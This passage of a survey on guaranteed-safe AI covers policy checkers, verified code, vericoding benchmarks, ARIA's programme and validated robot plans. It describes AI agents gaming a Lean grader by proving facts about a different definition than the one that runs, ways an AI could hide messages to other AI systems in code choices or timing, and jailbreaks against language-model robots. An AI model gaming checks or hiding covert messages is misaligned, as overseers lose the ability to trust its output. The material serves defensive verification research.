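Later work keeps the same basic guarantee. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) restates the rule and its bounds, which put the probability of a correct answer between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1). *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) examines what happens when exchangeability fails, as it may if users phrase their questions differently or the operator switches to a new model. A hostile user who deliberately looks for questions the system gets wrong also breaks exchangeability. Domain certification holds against such a user, but it doesn't check whether the output is true.

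### Agreement with a written policy

For some questions, a document determines the right answer. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sells a tool that checks a chatbot's answers against such documents. In *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS promises "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that answers follow the documents' rules. An, Bayless and colleagues explain how the tool works in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*.

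Language models first translate the policy into logical rules, which people can review and correct. When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the exchange into a premise (the facts of the case) and a conclusion (what the answer claims). A solver, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true at once, then checks whether the conclusion follows from the rules and the premise.

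Imagine an airline with this policy: "Passengers who did not travel can claim a full refund if we cancelled the flight or delayed it by at least five hours. After a delay of at least two hours, passengers can instead take a voucher for half the fare. Accepting the voucher ends any right to a refund." In logic, the policy becomes two rules:

refund ↔ (cancelled ∨ delay ≥ 5) ∧ ¬travelled ∧ ¬accepted

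delay ≥ 2 → voucher

Here ↔ means "exactly when", → means "if ... then", ∨ is "or", ∧ is "and", and ¬ is "not". A customer writes that her flight was six hours late, that she stayed at home, and that she hasn't accepted a voucher. The premise is

delay = 6 ∧ ¬travelled ∧ ¬accepted.

| The chatbot's answer | Conclusion in logic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "You can claim a full refund." | refund | passes |
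| "You can't claim a refund, because we didn't cancel the flight." | ¬refund | fails |
| "You can take a voucher for half your fare." | voucher | passes |

To test the first answer, the solver searches for a case in which the rules and the premise hold but no refund is due. There is none, so the answer follows from the policy. The second answer fails because the rules and the premise imply the opposite. The third answer is true under the second rule, but a customer who acts on it accepts the voucher and loses the other half of her fare.

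The airline could fix this by also requiring each answer to mention every benefit that follows from the policy. This is still a rule about the text, and the voucher answer would fail it. But somebody has to list the benefits, and an answer that mentions the refund only at the end of a long response would still pass.

The check also misses facts that the policy's variables don't cover. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who says he can hand in homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. The statement may pass if the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake. The tool only reports its findings, so a company that wants to block unapproved answers has to build that step itself.

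### Errors in translation

The solver's step is a proof, but the translations on either side of it are not, and they account for most of the risk. An and colleagues tested the tool three times on each of 563 question-and-answer pairs, using policies that no person had corrected. They report 99.4% "soundness", their term for the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals. The tool made 10 wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions.

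This is a much weaker property than soundness in logic, and a tool that approved nothing would score 100%. The tool approved 179 answers, of which 10, or about one in 18, were wrong. It also approved only 14.9% of the answers that deserved approval. An and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that a company with thousands of daily conversations wants to know how often any request will lead to a wrong approval. They add that a rejected answer can go back for revision or to a human. That makes sense for the company, but a customer who receives an approved answer would care more about how often approved answers are wrong.

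Without the solver, three language models that judged the answers directly and had to agree made 30 errors in 396 approvals, or one in 13. The solver therefore made approvals only somewhat more reliable on this test, and it approved fewer than half as many answers. The tool did much better than the direct judges when a language model kept revising its rejected answers. After up to ten rounds, the tool had approved an answer to one of 14 questions that the source documents could not answer. The three judges together had approved answers to nine of these questions, and a single judge had approved answers to all 14.

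Human review of the rules helps. For Ryanair's refund policy, several hours of corrections reduced wrong approvals from two to zero and raised the share of good answers approved from 25% to 45.5%. But only 18 of the test answers deserved rejection, so a true error rate of 15% could still have produced no errors. The reviewers also had access to about two-thirds of the tests.

The review also found problems in the policy itself. It opens by denying refunds to passengers who don't travel on a flight that operated, and gives exceptions much later, including one for people whom the airline refused to let board. The translation turned both passages into strict rules, which contradict each other for such a passenger. Since anything follows from a contradiction, a checker that didn't test for contradictions would approve every answer. The tool tests for them first, so it rejected the answer, even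 though it was correct. Another passage offers a refund after a five-hour delay but doesn't specify whether people who flew anyway qualify, and a solver can't determine what the airline meant.

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett) looks for mistranslations by translating the logic back into English, translating that into logic again, and checking that the two formal versions are equivalent. The paper treats agreement as evidence that the translation is faithful, but it cannot be proof, because a mistake in the first translation can survive the round trip. If the first translation changes "at least five hours" to "more than five hours", accurate later translations will preserve the error.

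Some rules are hard to turn into formal checks at all. *interwhen* (2026) formalizes a shop's rule about where to send refunds for cancelled orders, but describes guidelines such as "prioritize customer satisfaction" as harder to check. AWS advises against using automated reasoning for subjective decisions.

### Mathematical answers with a proof

Mathematics avoids much of this trouble because mathematicians have already written large parts of it in formal languages. An and colleagues point out that work on translating mathematics into logic usually starts with an existing formal theory, so only the problem itself needs translating.

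Suppose someone asks an assistant whether *n*² + *n* is even for every whole number *n*. The assistant writes the claim and a proof in the language of a proof assistant such as Lean. The proof uses the fact that the expression equals *n*(*n* + 1) and that one of two consecutive numbers is always even. A small program called the kernel checks each step. If it accepts the proof, the formal claim follows from the axioms. The guarantee depends on the kernel being correct and the axioms being consistent, but not on which questions people usually ask.

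The formal claim must also match the question. In Lean's natural numbers, 3 − 5 equals 0 because there are no negative numbers. If an assistant used natural numbers to translate "Can income minus costs ever be negative?", the kernel would accept a proof that it can't. A person who reads the formal claim could notice the mistranslation, but many people who ask an assistant for help with mathematics couldn't.

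Even if the translation is correct, the proof establishes only the mathematics. For example, a proof that a 20-kilogram child needs 300 milligrams at 15 milligrams per kilogram doesn't show that 15 milligrams per kilogram is the right dose.

### The limits of filtering by meaning

All these methods check something narrower than whether a text is harmful. Two groups of theorists have asked whether a filter could judge harm directly. Glukhov and colleagues first consider text that describes a program. By a classical theorem, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether its behaviour is acceptable. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem assumes unlimited memory and so doesn't strictly apply to real computers, but judging what a program will do is hard in practice too.

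The next result does apply to texts of limited length. A model can express a forbidden message in a form that only its recipient understands, so a filter without information about what the recipient can decode must forbid everything or nothing. The result assumes that the model can disguise a message in any such form and that the filter must treat every disguised version as equally forbidden.

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) study filters with limited computing power. They prove that for some models, no filter much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. They also prove that even a filter that runs longer than the model cannot tell some harmful answers from safe ones if the filter has no direct access to the standard of harm. Both results assume that certain puzzles cannot be solved quickly,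 a common assumption in cryptography.

Ball and colleagues prove that some models defeat every filter placed outside them, which is weaker than their conclusion that such filters cannot make a model safe. They admit that the models in their proofs are contrived, but reply that weaknesses which looked artificial have often led to real attacks in cryptography. They also note that filtering answers is trivial when harm is easy to recognise, and a wrong refund decision is fairly easy to recognise once the refund rules are written in logic.

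The theorems also assume that the filter lets harmless text through. A guaranteed-safe verifier may reject harmless text that lacks a certificate, so the theorems don't contradict the approach. However, such a verifier would reject almost all open-ended advice.

Glukhov and colleagues also argue that someone can ask for harmless pieces in separate conversations and assemble them into something harmful, provided the person knows how the pieces fit together and the system treats the conversations independently. This argument does affect certificates, because every answer could carry a valid one. A verifier that remembered all of a customer's conversations could check the combination, but the customer could open a second account or use another company's assistant. Glukhov and colleagues instead recommend standard computer-security measures such as access controls and user monitoring, which reduce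 the risk without guaranteeing anything about the answers.

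## Code delivered with a proof

A proof in Lean can settle a mathematical claim, but its consequences depend on what the reader does with it. A program is also a mathematical object, and a computer can run it. A proof about a program therefore also proves what the machine will do, as long as the hardware works and the program is translated faithfully into machine instructions.

A general AI system can make use of this without acting in the world itself:

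1. A person, or another model, writes a specification of what the program must do.
2. The untrusted AI writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification.
3. A small trusted checker accepts or rejects the proof.
4. Someone runs the program, but only if the checker has accepted the proof.

The AI delivers a verified artifact, meaning a deliverable such as code that comes with a proof the recipient can check without trusting the AI. This works even if the AI is careless or malicious, because a faulty proof fails the check. Rejection is fairly harmless compared with leaving an urgent medical question unanswered, because a company that gets no program can usually ask again or hire a programmer. The same method works for other deliverables, such as plans, if someone can state formally what the deliverable must achieve.

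### Proof-carrying code

The idea is older than language models. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) describes how a computer can determine with certainty that a program from an untrusted source is safe to run. The computer's owner, called the host, first defines a safety policy, for instance that a program may use only its own part of the memory. The program's supplier must provide a proof that the program obeys the policy. The host checks the proof quickly, without using cryptography or consulting anyone else.

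A proof shows that a program obeys the policy, whereas a digital signature shows only who wrote the program. If an attacker alters the program on its way to the host, either the proof no longer fits and the host rejects the program, or the altered program still obeys the policy. The supplier has to find the proof, which is harder than the host's task of checking it.

One policy of this kind can cover thousands of programs because it only lists things that none of them may do. A program that does nothing would satisfy it, but people who ask an AI for a program also want it to do a particular job, so each job needs its own specification.

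Sometimes an existing program can serve as the specification, as the old C program does in the C-to-Rust example from Dalrymple and colleagues. Nobody has to describe the job from scratch, but a faithful translation also preserves the old program's mistakes. If an old payroll program wrongly rounds every salary down to a whole pound, the translation will too.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes large-scale rewriting of software in verified form, and suggests that AI could infer specifications from old code and its tests. The essay argues that this would help defenders more than AI bug-finding tools do, because attackers can use those tools to find bugs to exploit but gain nothing from a proof that a certain kind of bug is absent.

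### One small function

Suppose a manufacturer is recalling a faulty kettle. The manufacturer has a list of customer numbers, one for each kettle sold, and some customers bought several. To send each customer one letter, it asks an AI for a program that returns the customer numbers in ascending order without repeats. For the list 5, 3, 5, 2, 3, the program should return 2, 3, 5.

Someone writes this specification for a list of purchases *l* and a result *r*:

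- A number *x* is in *r* exactly when *x* is in *l* and occurs once in *r*.
- The numbers in *r* are in ascending order.

A program that ignores the purchases and always returns an empty list satisfies the specification, even though the specification looks right. No number is in the empty list or occurs once in it, so both sides of "exactly when" are false for every *x* and the condition holds. An empty list is also in ascending order, so the checker accepts the proof, and the manufacturer sends no letters.

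This example is real except for the kettles. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, found the same flaw in a task from an earlier collection. A language model answered with the empty list and a valid proof, but the empty list would have failed the test example that came with the task, whose correct answer had six numbers.

The flaw is the position of "occurs once in *r*". Because it is one of the conditions for being in *r*, the program can leave out any customer it likes. For the five purchases above, the specification accepts all eight lists that one can make by deleting numbers from 2, 3, 5. A stronger version is:

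- A number *x* is in *r* exactly when *x* is in *l*.
- Each number in *r* is smaller than the next.

"Smaller" rules out repeats, and the only acceptable result is now 2, 3, 5.

A correct program can start with an empty result and insert the purchases one at a time. To insert *x*, it goes through the result from the beginning. If it finds *x*, it leaves the result unchanged. If it finds a larger number first, it puts *x* before that number. If it finds neither, it adds *x* at the end.

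The proof obligation is the statement that the AI has to prove. Here it is that for *every* list *l*, the program's result satisfies both conditions. There are infinitely many lists, so the proof uses induction:

1. Before the first purchase, the result is empty. It contains exactly the customers seen so far, namely none, and nothing is out of order.
2. Suppose both conditions hold after some number of purchases, and the next purchase is by customer *x*. If *x* is already in the result, the program meets *x* before any larger number, because the result is in ascending order, and changes nothing. If *x* is new, the program puts it after all the smaller numbers and before all the larger ones. The order is still correct, and the result has gained exactly one customer, *x*.
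3. Both conditions therefore hold after every purchase, including the last.

Once the checker accepts a formal version of this proof, the manufacturer knows that the program will never drop anyone on the purchase list. It still doesn't know whether the list includes people who paid in cash, or whether the letters will arrive. Guaranteeing either would again need a world model.

### How often AI systems succeed

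Bursuc and colleagues call writing a program and its proof from a formal specification "vericoding". In "vibe coding", by contrast, a model writes a program from an informal description, without a proof. Their benchmark contains 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus verifies Rust programs. Both try to find the proof automatically but need hints from the author. In Lean, the author writes more of the proof explicitly.

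| System | Specifications | Solved by at least one of nine models | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 82% | 68% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Verus | 2,334 | 44% | 31% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 7,141 | 27% | 18% (GPT-5) |

The success rates cover only tasks that passed quality checks, and the Lean figures also leave out about 4,000 tasks with weaker specifications. Each model usually had five attempts and received the verifier's error messages after each failure. Bursuc and colleagues suspect that models do worse in Lean because their training concentrates on proofs of mathematical theorems. A Verus proof must also account for machine details, such as numbers too large for the memory reserved for them.

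The choice of system also affects which software users have to trust. With Lean, they mainly have to trust its small kernel. Dafny and Verus rely on a large automatic solver, and a bug in the solver could cause them to accept a false claim. The system with the highest success rate in the table therefore requires trusting a larger component.

These tasks are small, with solutions typically under 100 lines. The programs were easy for the models to write, but the proofs were hard. Scores also become outdated quickly. On an older set of Dafny tasks, where the program is given and the model writes only the proof, the best result was 68% in June 2024. By the time of the vericoding paper, Claude Opus 4.1 solved 89% of these tasks, and 96% were solved by at least one model.

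Useful software usually consists of many functions that depend on each other. Earlier benchmarks with whole repositories, such as *VeriSoftBench* (2026), supplied the code and required only proofs. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) required AI agents to write both the code and the proofs. It rebuilt 43 real projects in Lean, 30 of them from Python and the rest from languages designed for verification, with 743 functions to write and 2,705 specifications to prove. Each agent had 90 minutes per project and could run Lean any number of times.

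The best agent, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, completed 27 of the 43 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8, and GPT-5.5 at its default setting completed 2. On ten projects, every agent failed, even when the code was supplied. GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the specifications, but a project with one unproved specification may still contain the bug that this specification would have ruled out. Nine of the 16 projects that GPT-5.5 left unfinished had more than ten specifications still to prove.

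Most of the work goes into the proofs. Halfway through the time limit, the median GPT-5.5 project had 65 lines of program and well over 800 lines of proof, and only the proof kept growing after that. The agents did worst on specifications that require the output to account for every relevant input, failing 47.1% of them. In the kettle example, this means proving that no customer is missing from the list. That requirement is easy to prove for one small function and much harder when the customer numbers pass through a dozen functions first.

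Some agents tried to get around the check. Of the specifications that GPT-5.5 failed when it had to write both code and proof, 14% failed because the grader classified the attempt as cheating. Lean has a feature that lets a programmer prove facts about one definition and have the computer run a different one. The kernel would accept such a proof, even though the proof doesn't cover the program that runs. Ye and colleagues look for tricks like this with fixed rules and a second language model, so part of their check is not a proof. An operator could ban this feature, but someone would still have to make sure that the proof is about the program people will use.

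### A valid proof of the wrong thing

The benchmarks discussed so far supply the specification, but in ordinary use somebody has to write it. This often takes more effort than proving the program correct, according to *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026). People who ask an assistant for a program rarely know a formal language, so they would probably leave the specification to an AI as well. A mistake in the specification is particularly dangerous because the proof can still be valid.

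Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. Bursuc and colleagues examined a random sample of successful solutions by hand. The specification was too weak in roughly 9% of them and poorly translated from another language in a further 15%. About a quarter of these programs therefore had a proof of something other than what the original author meant. Humans had written some of the weak specifications.

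*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt an earlier team's method for writing Python programs by way of Dafny and ran it on a standard set of programming problems with Claude Opus 4.7. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs contained no postcondition, a statement of what must be true of the result. Dafny had checked that these programs would finish and were well formed, but not that they gave the right answer. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a property defined in the separate specification.

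The result mainly shows that a program may be called "verified" when nobody has proved anything about its answers. It does not show that 98% of the specifications were empty, because a postcondition can be meaningful without referring to a separate document, as Vempaty and colleagues acknowledge. The method also came with no promise of a general proof, because its instructions gave the model examples of correct results but no postconditions.

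Their own system is more informative about specification errors because it requires every program to have a postcondition tied to a specification, which one AI agent writes and others must satisfy. Of the programs that passed, 11.5% on one set of Rust problems and 14.8% on another still failed tests that the system had not seen. Some of these failures may come from faulty tests or from the conversion to Rust, but if the tests and tools are sound, the specification must have omitted a requirement. The true share of programs with specification errors could be higher, since tests don't catch every error.

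Trivial specifications seem less common than inadequate ones. Of the 115 failures that *Re:Form* (2025) analyzed, 60 were specifications weaker than the correct one, 51 were specifications that the verifier could not prove, and only 4 were trivial. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) gives the example of requiring a list's length to be at least zero, which no bug can violate. A person can easily notice this kind of mistake. The flaw in the kettle specification is harder to see, because each line on its own sounds like something the manufacturer wants.

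A specification can also copy the bugs it should catch. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) had models write specifications from a task description and an incorrect program. Usually the verifier could not prove the program against the resulting specification. When it could, the reason was more often that the model had followed the program instead of the description than that the specification was merely too weak. Following the program accounted for 82% of the incorrect programs accepted under GPT-5.5's specifications. So it seems sensible to have the specification written first, by a person or model that never sees the program, though two copies of the same model may still misread an ambiguous request in the same way.

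Other evidence is more encouraging. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) compared AI-written specifications for 110 programs with those of experts and found 106 logically equivalent. Claude Opus 4.5 got the other four right with another attempt, and the programs' tests reliably exposed wrong or incomplete specifications. Results for C are worse. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) reports only modest success on 303 functions, with repeated mistakes in how the specifications described memory. AI systems can evidently write good specifications for small, familiar programs that come with good tests, but these results don't show how well they would do on an unusual program without tests.

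Several checks can find errors in the specification. One is to run the postcondition as an ordinary test on both right and wrong results. If the manufacturer had tested the purchases 5, 3, 5, 2, 3 with an empty result, it would have seen that the first specification accepts this wrong result. This check finds only the errors that somebody thinks to test for. A second check is to prove that no input has two acceptable results. The first kettle specification would fail this check, since it accepts both the empty list and 2, 3, 5. But a specification that mistakenly requires descending order would pass, because it allows only one result.

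Ye and colleagues built a check for the opposite mistake, a specification too strict for any program to satisfy. Their agents could submit either a program or a proof that no program could meet the specification. While the team was building the benchmark, this check exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. It can't detect a weak specification, because many programs satisfy it.

A guarantee of safety may not require a full description of the job. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends specifying safety separately from performance, by listing the conditions that the system must never enter. A rule that the program may not open a network connection or delete files is short, and experts can write it once and reuse it for many programs, much like Necula's policy. This is probably the most practical way to give ordinary users some protection, since they would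 not have to write anything. However, such a rule does not prevent the harm a program causes by doing its job badly, as when the program that returns an empty list leaves thousands of people with a dangerous kettle.

### ARIA's change of plan

Safeguarded AI, the largest programme devoted to guaranteed-safe AI, has moved towards verified artifacts. The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds it with £59 million. Dalrymple, lead author of the guaranteed-safe AI paper, designed the programme and ran it until Ammann took over as director.

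The original plan for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme, in early 2024, was to demonstrate AI systems working under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy grids, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs. According to the programme's website, the demonstrations were meant to offer a less risky alternative to the general-purpose chat interface.

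The plan changed in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview, Dalrymple says he had been about to choose a team to develop specialised AI for the programme, but would probably have chosen nobody. General models had improved so quickly that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills without ARIA's help. ARIA cancelled the competition and moved the £18 million reserved for the machine-learning work into tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. It later dropped a planned funding round for applications such as energy grids and gave priority to cybersecurity.

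In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann describes the new aim as open-source tools that let fleets of AI agents produce verified artifacts much faster than people can. She also writes that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. One reason for the change, according to ARIA's website, is that the original plan relied on the possibility that developers would not make high-risk AI openly available, a hypothesis that ARIA says events have falsified.

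This considerably changes what the guarantee covers. In the original plan, a dangerous AI system could have affected the world only through the verifier. Under the new plan, people use AI systems that are already widely available to build things that are hard to attack. Dalrymple's leading example in the interview is a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, whose connections once ran over dedicated wires and now run over the internet. A proof about the firewall limits what an attacker, human or AI, can do to the grid, but not what the AI that wrote the firewall does elsewhere.

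There is some evidence that such software resists attack. HACMS, an American military research programme, built systems with verified components, including the core of an operating system, and they withstood sustained attacks by professional hackers, including on a helicopter with a crew. But the effort of proving software correct has grown steeply with its size, and ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can change that for software and hardware in real use. These projects are still testing the idea, so the thesis is best read as a reasoned bet.

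Ammann expects that as AI takes over more of the proving, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to inspect carefully. She wants tools that show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Given how often specifications turn out to be wrong, such tools seem at least as important as faster proofs. Relying on human inspection also makes reviewers' time scarce. Agents could produce a thousand specifications overnight, and a reviewer who spent half an hour on each would need 500 hours.

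### Hidden messages in correct programs

Even a correct specification may leave the AI some freedom in how it writes the code. Critics of guaranteed-safe AI worry that it could use this freedom for steganography, which means hiding a message inside something that looks innocent. For example, a program could meet its specification while the order of its lines encodes instructions to another AI system.

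*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers that the AI should prove that its solution is correct and that no other solution is. The AI can then only give this solution or decline to answer, so its choice conveys at most one bit of information.

More generally, if *n* solutions are acceptable, the AI has *n* + 1 options including declining, so one answer can carry a hidden message of at most log₂(*n* + 1) bits. Suppose the manufacturer asks directly for the list of customers instead of a program. The weak specification accepts eight lists for the five purchases, so the limit is log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. The strengthened specification, which protects the customers, accepts only one list, so the limit falls to one bit.

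At one bit per request, an AI that answers or declines 1,000 requests can send up to 1,000 bits to anyone who sees which ones it answered. An answer can also be harmful even if it is unique. A question about how to make a poison might have only one correct answer, and the safety specification still has to rule that answer out.

The text of a program can also carry a message, because the strengthened specification determines only the *result* for every list of purchases. The AI can still choose the names of variables, the order of independent steps, and whether to remove repeats before or after sorting. If each line of a 500-line program allowed just one free choice between two options, the program would have 2⁵⁰⁰ correct versions. By choosing among them, the AI could send 500 bits, enough for a message of about 60 characters, to any programmer or AI system that later reads the code.

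Programs that meet the same specifications can also run at different speeds, because specifications rarely mention speed. In five cases, the agents tested by Ye and colleagues replaced a complicated method with a simpler, slower one that met the same specifications. Their reason was innocent, since the simpler program was easier to prove correct. But an AI could also write a program that pauses slightly whenever a particular customer appears, and anyone who timed it would learn that the customer was on the list.

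Requiring the shortest correct program, and the first alphabetically if several tie, leaves only one acceptable program. The AI would then have to prove that no shorter program works, which is infeasible for almost any program of practical size. An easier measure is to delete the comments, rename all variables in a standard way and discard the proof once the checker has accepted it. This removes the easiest places to hide information, but the AI could still hide some in its choice of method.

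The essay therefore suggests a weaker requirement, an upper limit on the entropy of the AI's choice. Entropy is the average amount of information that the choice reveals, in bits. It depends on how likely the AI is to pick each solution. Nobody can determine this for an opaque system, so a cautious verifier has to assume the worst case and count all the acceptable solutions. They can be hard to count, but a limit on length gives an easy, though loose, upper bound. A 1,000-character program written with the 95 characters on a standard keyboard could carry up to about 6,570 bits.

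How much this matters depends on who receives the deliverable and how capable the AI is. For a sorted list or an exact sum, a proof of uniqueness is realistic and closes the channel almost completely. Most programs that people request from assistants have even more acceptable solutions than the kettle example. Someone who asks for a website or a game wants the AI to make thousands of choices for them, and limiting those choices to a few bits would defeat the purpose of asking.

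## Plans checked before anyone carries them out

A plan can be checked before anyone carries it out, just as a program can be checked before it runs. A programming language defines exactly what each instruction does, but nothing comparable defines what happens when a robot opens a door. So to prove anything about a plan, somebody first has to write a world model that describes what each action does.

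Researchers in automated planning, a field much older than language models, call this world model a domain model. It lists the available actions, along with each action's preconditions (facts that must be true before it can be taken) and effects (facts it makes true or false). Most researchers write these models in a standard language called PDDL and describe the starting state and the goal in a second file. A small program called a validator then goes through a proposed plan and tracks which facts are true after each step.

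### A cup of tea in five steps

Suppose a household robot with one hand has to bring a cup of tea from the kitchen to the bedroom. The hall lies between the two rooms, and the bedroom door is closed. Someone has written this domain model:

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Go from one room to the next | The robot is in the first room, and the way is open | The robot is in the second room |
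| Pick up the cup | The robot is in the same room as the cup, and its hand is empty | The robot holds the cup |
| Put down the cup | The robot holds the cup | The cup stands in the robot's room, and the hand is empty |
| Open the bedroom door | The robot is in the hall, and its hand is empty | The way between hall and bedroom is open |

The goal is that the cup stands in the bedroom. There is also a safety rule that the cup must never stand in the hall, where a toddler plays. A language model proposes:

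1. Pick up the cup.
2. Go to the hall.
3. Open the bedroom door.
4. Go to the bedroom.
5. Put down the cup.

After step 2 of this sensible-sounding plan, the robot is in the hall with the cup in its only hand. The validator stops at step 3 and returns a counterexample, because opening the door requires an empty hand and the robot has held the cup since step 1. A program adds this counterexample to the language model's next prompt.

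The model might respond by having the robot put the cup down in the hall, open the door and pick the cup up again. The robot could carry out this plan and reach the goal, but the validator rejects it because leaving the cup in the hall, even for a moment, breaks the safety rule. On its third attempt, the model has the robot open the door first and then go back for the tea, and the validator accepts the plan.

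*SLoSa* (2026), a method for training small language models to plan for robots, uses the same order of checks. Its verifier looks at the safety rules only once it has a complete plan that the robot could execute. If the plan takes the world from state *s*₀ through *s*₁ and so on to *s_T*, the two requirements are

goal reached: *s_T* satisfies *G*

safe: the whole sequence *s*₀, *s*₁, ..., *s_T* satisfies *C*

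where *G* is the goal and *C* is the set of safety rules.

The list of states is the certificate, and anyone with the domain model can recompute it quickly. Relative to that model, the probability of failure is zero. But classical planning treats the world as static, fully observable and deterministic, as *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) explains. Nothing changes unless the robot acts, and every action has a predictable result. If the toddler shuts the bedroom door while the robot is fetching the tea, the proof no longer applies. The tank's model in the heater example was less strict, because it allowed a range of temperatures instead of predicting one.

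### Language models with external critics

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of pairing a language model with a validator in this way. The language model generates a candidate plan, and a set of critics examines it. A critic may simply reject the plan, name one error, list all the errors or suggest a repair. "Hard" critics check correctness, for instance with VAL, a standard validator. "Soft" critics judge qualities such as style and may be language models, so they add nothing to the guarantee.

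In Blocks World, a puzzle about stacking blocks, GPT-4 alone solved about a third of the tasks. With feedback from the plan validator VAL, the success rate rose to 82% within 15 rounds. When the actions and objects were given misleading names, the success rate with feedback was only about 10%, because the language model rarely guessed a plausible plan. Every plan the system returned had still passed the validator, so it usually failed by returning no plan rather than a bad one. Having the language model check its own work was no substitute for the validator. GPT-4's results on a graph-colouring puzzle got worse when it did this, because it failed to recognise correct answers and replaced them.

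The title's claim that language models can't plan is now out of date. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models 360 new tasks based on a planning competition. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, the best conventional planner solved 234, and GPT-3.5 solved none. Plans still need a validator, though. Gemini failed on 115 tasks, and one of GPT-5's valid plans had 1,729 steps, which would be tedious to check by hand. Corrêa and colleagues ran every plan through VAL because a language model's plan isn't guaranteed to be correct.

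Kambhampati and colleagues propose that human experts write the domain model once for each domain, with a language model suggesting actions, preconditions and effects. They describe a plan that passes validation as "guaranteed correct by its model". But a domain model of a real house can be wrong, unlike the one for Blocks World, which defines the puzzle. If the expert had forgotten that opening the door takes an empty hand, the validator would have approved the original five steps, and the robot would have reached the door with hot tea in its only hand.

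### Travel plans from a constraint solver

A solver can also search for the plan itself. Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*, tested this on requests for trips within the United States, with constraints such as budget, transport and type of accommodation. A language model turns the request into steps, then turns the steps into code that states the constraints formally. A solver then searches for a combination of flights, hotels, restaurants and attractions that meets all the constraints.

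On 180 requests, o1-preview, then OpenAI's strongest reasoning model, produced an acceptable plan 10% of the time on its own. The solver-based method reached 93.3% with Claude 3 Opus, and 93.9% on a further 1,000 requests. The solver took 38 seconds on average, though 1.3% of requests ran past the 30-minute limit.

If no trip meets the constraints, the solver identifies a set of them that can't all be met at once. For one request, it reported that the first flight was invalid. The language model looked up the connections, found no flight between St. Petersburg and Rockford, and suggested another destination. In tests with simulated users who insisted on some of their wishes, the method turned an average of 82% of impossible requests in one dataset, and 92% in another, into requests that could be met.

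The world model combines three worked examples, which the researchers wrote to show how to express a trip as constraints, with a database of flights and prices and new constraints that the language model writes for every request. If the language model makes a mistake in those constraints, the solver can't catch it and will correctly solve the wrong problem. With Claude 3 Opus, the method delivered 954 plans for the 1,000 requests, and 15 of them broke a requirement. With Mistral Large, a weaker model, 21 of the 699 delivered plans did. Hao and colleagues also warn that the method cannot recognise unsafe or incorrect information in the database. For example, a formally verified plan may include a hotel that has closed.

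### Temporal-logic guards for robots

Many safety rules concern the order of events, such as "never enter the laboratory before the alarm is off". Temporal logic expresses such rules with operators like "always", "eventually" and "until". *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023) used temporal logic to enforce constraints on robots directed by language models, but people had to state each constraint, which is difficult when a robot enters unfamiliar buildings.

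Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, have a language model work out the constraints instead. Their system, RoboGuard, works as follows:

1. A designer writes general rules. In the experiments, these were to respect privacy, not to harm anyone physically and to avoid potentially hazardous areas.
2. The robot builds a map of the regions and objects around it.
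3. A language model that never sees the user's instructions applies the rules to the map and writes temporal-logic formulas, for instance that the robot must not go to the region where a person is standing.
4. A program turns the formulas into an automaton, a diagram of safe and unsafe conditions, and runs the proposed plan through it.
5. If the plan ends in a safe condition, the robot may follow it. Otherwise the program replaces it with one that satisfies the formulas.

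Ravichandran and colleagues proved that the result always satisfies the formulas, whatever plan the robot's language model proposes. They then attacked the robot with prompts designed to make it do things like block an emergency exit or knock a shelf onto someone. In simulation, the most effective attack made the robot carry out a harmful plan in 92.3% of attempts without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. An attacker who could see the guard's internal state succeeded 5.2% of the time. All the harmless test tasks still worked, and on a real robot the guard stopped all the attacks.

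The theorem rules out any violation of the formulas, so the remaining failures must come from the formulas themselves. In some experiments, for example, the guard had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. When the researchers stopped the guard's language model from reasoning step by step before it wrote the formulas, the success rate of attacks in one set of environments rose from 4.3% to 12.8%, even though the theorem still held.

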